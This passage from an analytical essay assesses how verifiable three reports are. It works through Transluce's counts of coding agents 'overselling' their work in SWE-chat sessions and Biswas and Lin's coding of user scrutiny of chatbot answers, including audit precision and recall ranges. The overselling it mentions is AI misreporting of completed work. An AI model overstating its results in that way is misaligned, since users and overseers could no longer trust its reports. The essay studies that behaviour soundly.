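An outsider can do much of the checking with the public part of the data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting the sessions from software developers who had installed a logging tool and agreed to make their logs public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page lists an open licence, ODC-By 1.0. With the published rubric and the coding model's name and settings, anyone who can pay for the model can code the same kind of sessions in the same way.

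Coding exactly the same sessions is harder, because the collection keeps growing. It had 6,000 sessions according to an earlier abstract of *SWE-chat*, and almost 18,000 by September 2026. Transluce doesn't name the release it used or explain how it arrived at 4,990 sessions, which would be most of the earlier release but little more than a quarter of the later one. If an outsider coded the current collection and found overselling in 25% of sessions, the difference from Transluce's figure could come from the new sessions, the coder or an error by Transluce.

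The post ends with a link to the raw data but doesn't describe them. A recount requires a list of session identifiers with the coder's three answers for each. Transluce must already have this list, and publishing it would let other people do the missing human check on the public transcripts. The post gives no dates or tasks for the internal sessions, so readers can't tell what kind of work the 5.7% covers.

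### How users question AI answers

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people write after a chatbot answers them. They used conversations from ShareChat, which people had shared publicly, and from WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations collected. Each unit of analysis is an answer and the user's next message.

A pair qualifies if the answer contains a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message engages with it. The user is "checking" if she asks for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if she disputes the answer or offers a correction, and "accepting" if she carries on without doing any of these. Biswas and Lin group checking and challenging as "scrutiny" and find it in 28.7% of qualifying pairs.

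The paper clearly reports its denominator, which is the 368,644 of 489,283 labelled pairs that qualify. As a share of all labelled pairs, scrutiny would be 21.6%. The share of all answers that users questioned must be lower still, because answers that got no user reply aren't part of any pair.

Biswas and Lin developed the codebook on separate pilot cases and froze it before the final audit. Under its boundary rules, "Are you sure?" is checking, while a message that asks for a source and also proposes a correction is challenging, whether or not the correction is right. The codebook puts acknowledgements that are too ambiguous to interpret, such as a bare "ok", under "not qualifying", which removes them from the denominator. The paper doesn't report how many there were.

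Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that anyone can download, coded the pairs at a temperature of 0. All but 25 of the 489,308 pairs got a valid label. In the appendix, the researchers give the limits on how much text the model received and acknowledge that they didn't keep the exact build of the software that ran it.

One person then audited 650 pairs without seeing the model's labels:

| Model's label | Precision | Pairs audited |
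|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 81% | 200 |
| Checking | 89% | 200 |
| Challenging | 92% | 200 |
| Not qualifying | 92% | 50 |

Biswas and Lin state that they have no estimate of agreement between people because only one person coded the pairs. They describe a study that would provide one, in which at least two people would code a sample that deliberately includes borderline messages. Until someone runs that study, the precision figures show only how often the model matched one reader.

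They also say the audit can't measure recall because they sampled pairs according to the model's label. That would be true if they had audited only one label, but every pair has exactly one of four labels, and they sampled all four. Any checking or challenging the model missed therefore had a chance of appearing in the samples of "accepting" and "not qualifying" pairs. The auditor didn't see the model's labels and so presumably chose one of the four for each pair. If so, the data for estimating recall already exist, but the paper doesn't include the cross-table.

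Without that table, readers can calculate only a range for the scrutiny rate. It depends on what the wrongly labelled pairs really were:

| Wrong labels | Approximate pairs | For the lowest rate, they were really | For the highest rate, they were really |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% of "accepting" | 49,900 | Not qualifying | Checking or challenging |
| About 10% of "checking" and "challenging" | 10,600 | Accepting | The other of the two |
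| 8% of "not qualifying" | 9,700 | Accepting | Checking or challenging |
| Resulting scrutiny rate | | 29% | 44% |

The published 28.7% is at the very bottom of this range because every wrong "accepting" label lowers the measured rate. A pair with such a label either belonged in the numerator or didn't belong in the denominator. The range treats the audit's precision figures as exact, but the first of them could easily be off by five percentage points. I still think the scrutiny rate is more likely to be too low than too high. Sampling error is much smaller. The margin would be well under one percentage point, even after allowing for the similarity between pairs from the same conversation (the paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.207).

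Biswas and Lin do adjust another rate. Using lists of phrases, they found that 31.9% of the answers in qualifying pairs invoked research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. A person checked roughly 20 of the matches and judged 67% of them correct, which lowers the share to 21.4% and the ratio to about 16 to 1. Because the check was so small, they also give a range from 10 to 1 to 20 to 1, and they note that they don't know how many such answers the phrases missed.

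An outsider could rebuild most of this study. Both collections are public, and Biswas and Lin give the cut-off date for WildChat, the date they downloaded ShareChat, and their filters for language and country. They don't print the prompt or the full lists of phrases, so anyone recoding the pairs would have to write a prompt from the published rules and could expect somewhat different labels.

### What each report lets a reader verify

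Biswas and Lin's study is the easiest of the three to check, and OpenAI's estimates are the hardest. Each of these reports would become much more informative with one inexpensive addition:

| Report | What a reader can verify | What a reader has to trust | Cheapest addition that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | That the two rates have different units and definitions | Both rates | The share of 200 random flagged users whom clinicians confirm, and whether OpenAI had already corrected the 0.15% |
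| Transluce | The definition, and how the coder applies it to public sessions | Which sessions it judged, the accuracy of the labels, and everything about its internal sessions | A list of session identifiers with the coder's three answers, including tough calls |
| Biswas and Lin | The collections, the filters and the denominators, and roughly the rate, by recoding public conversations | One person's judgement of 650 pairs | The cross-table of the model's and the auditor's labels for those pairs |
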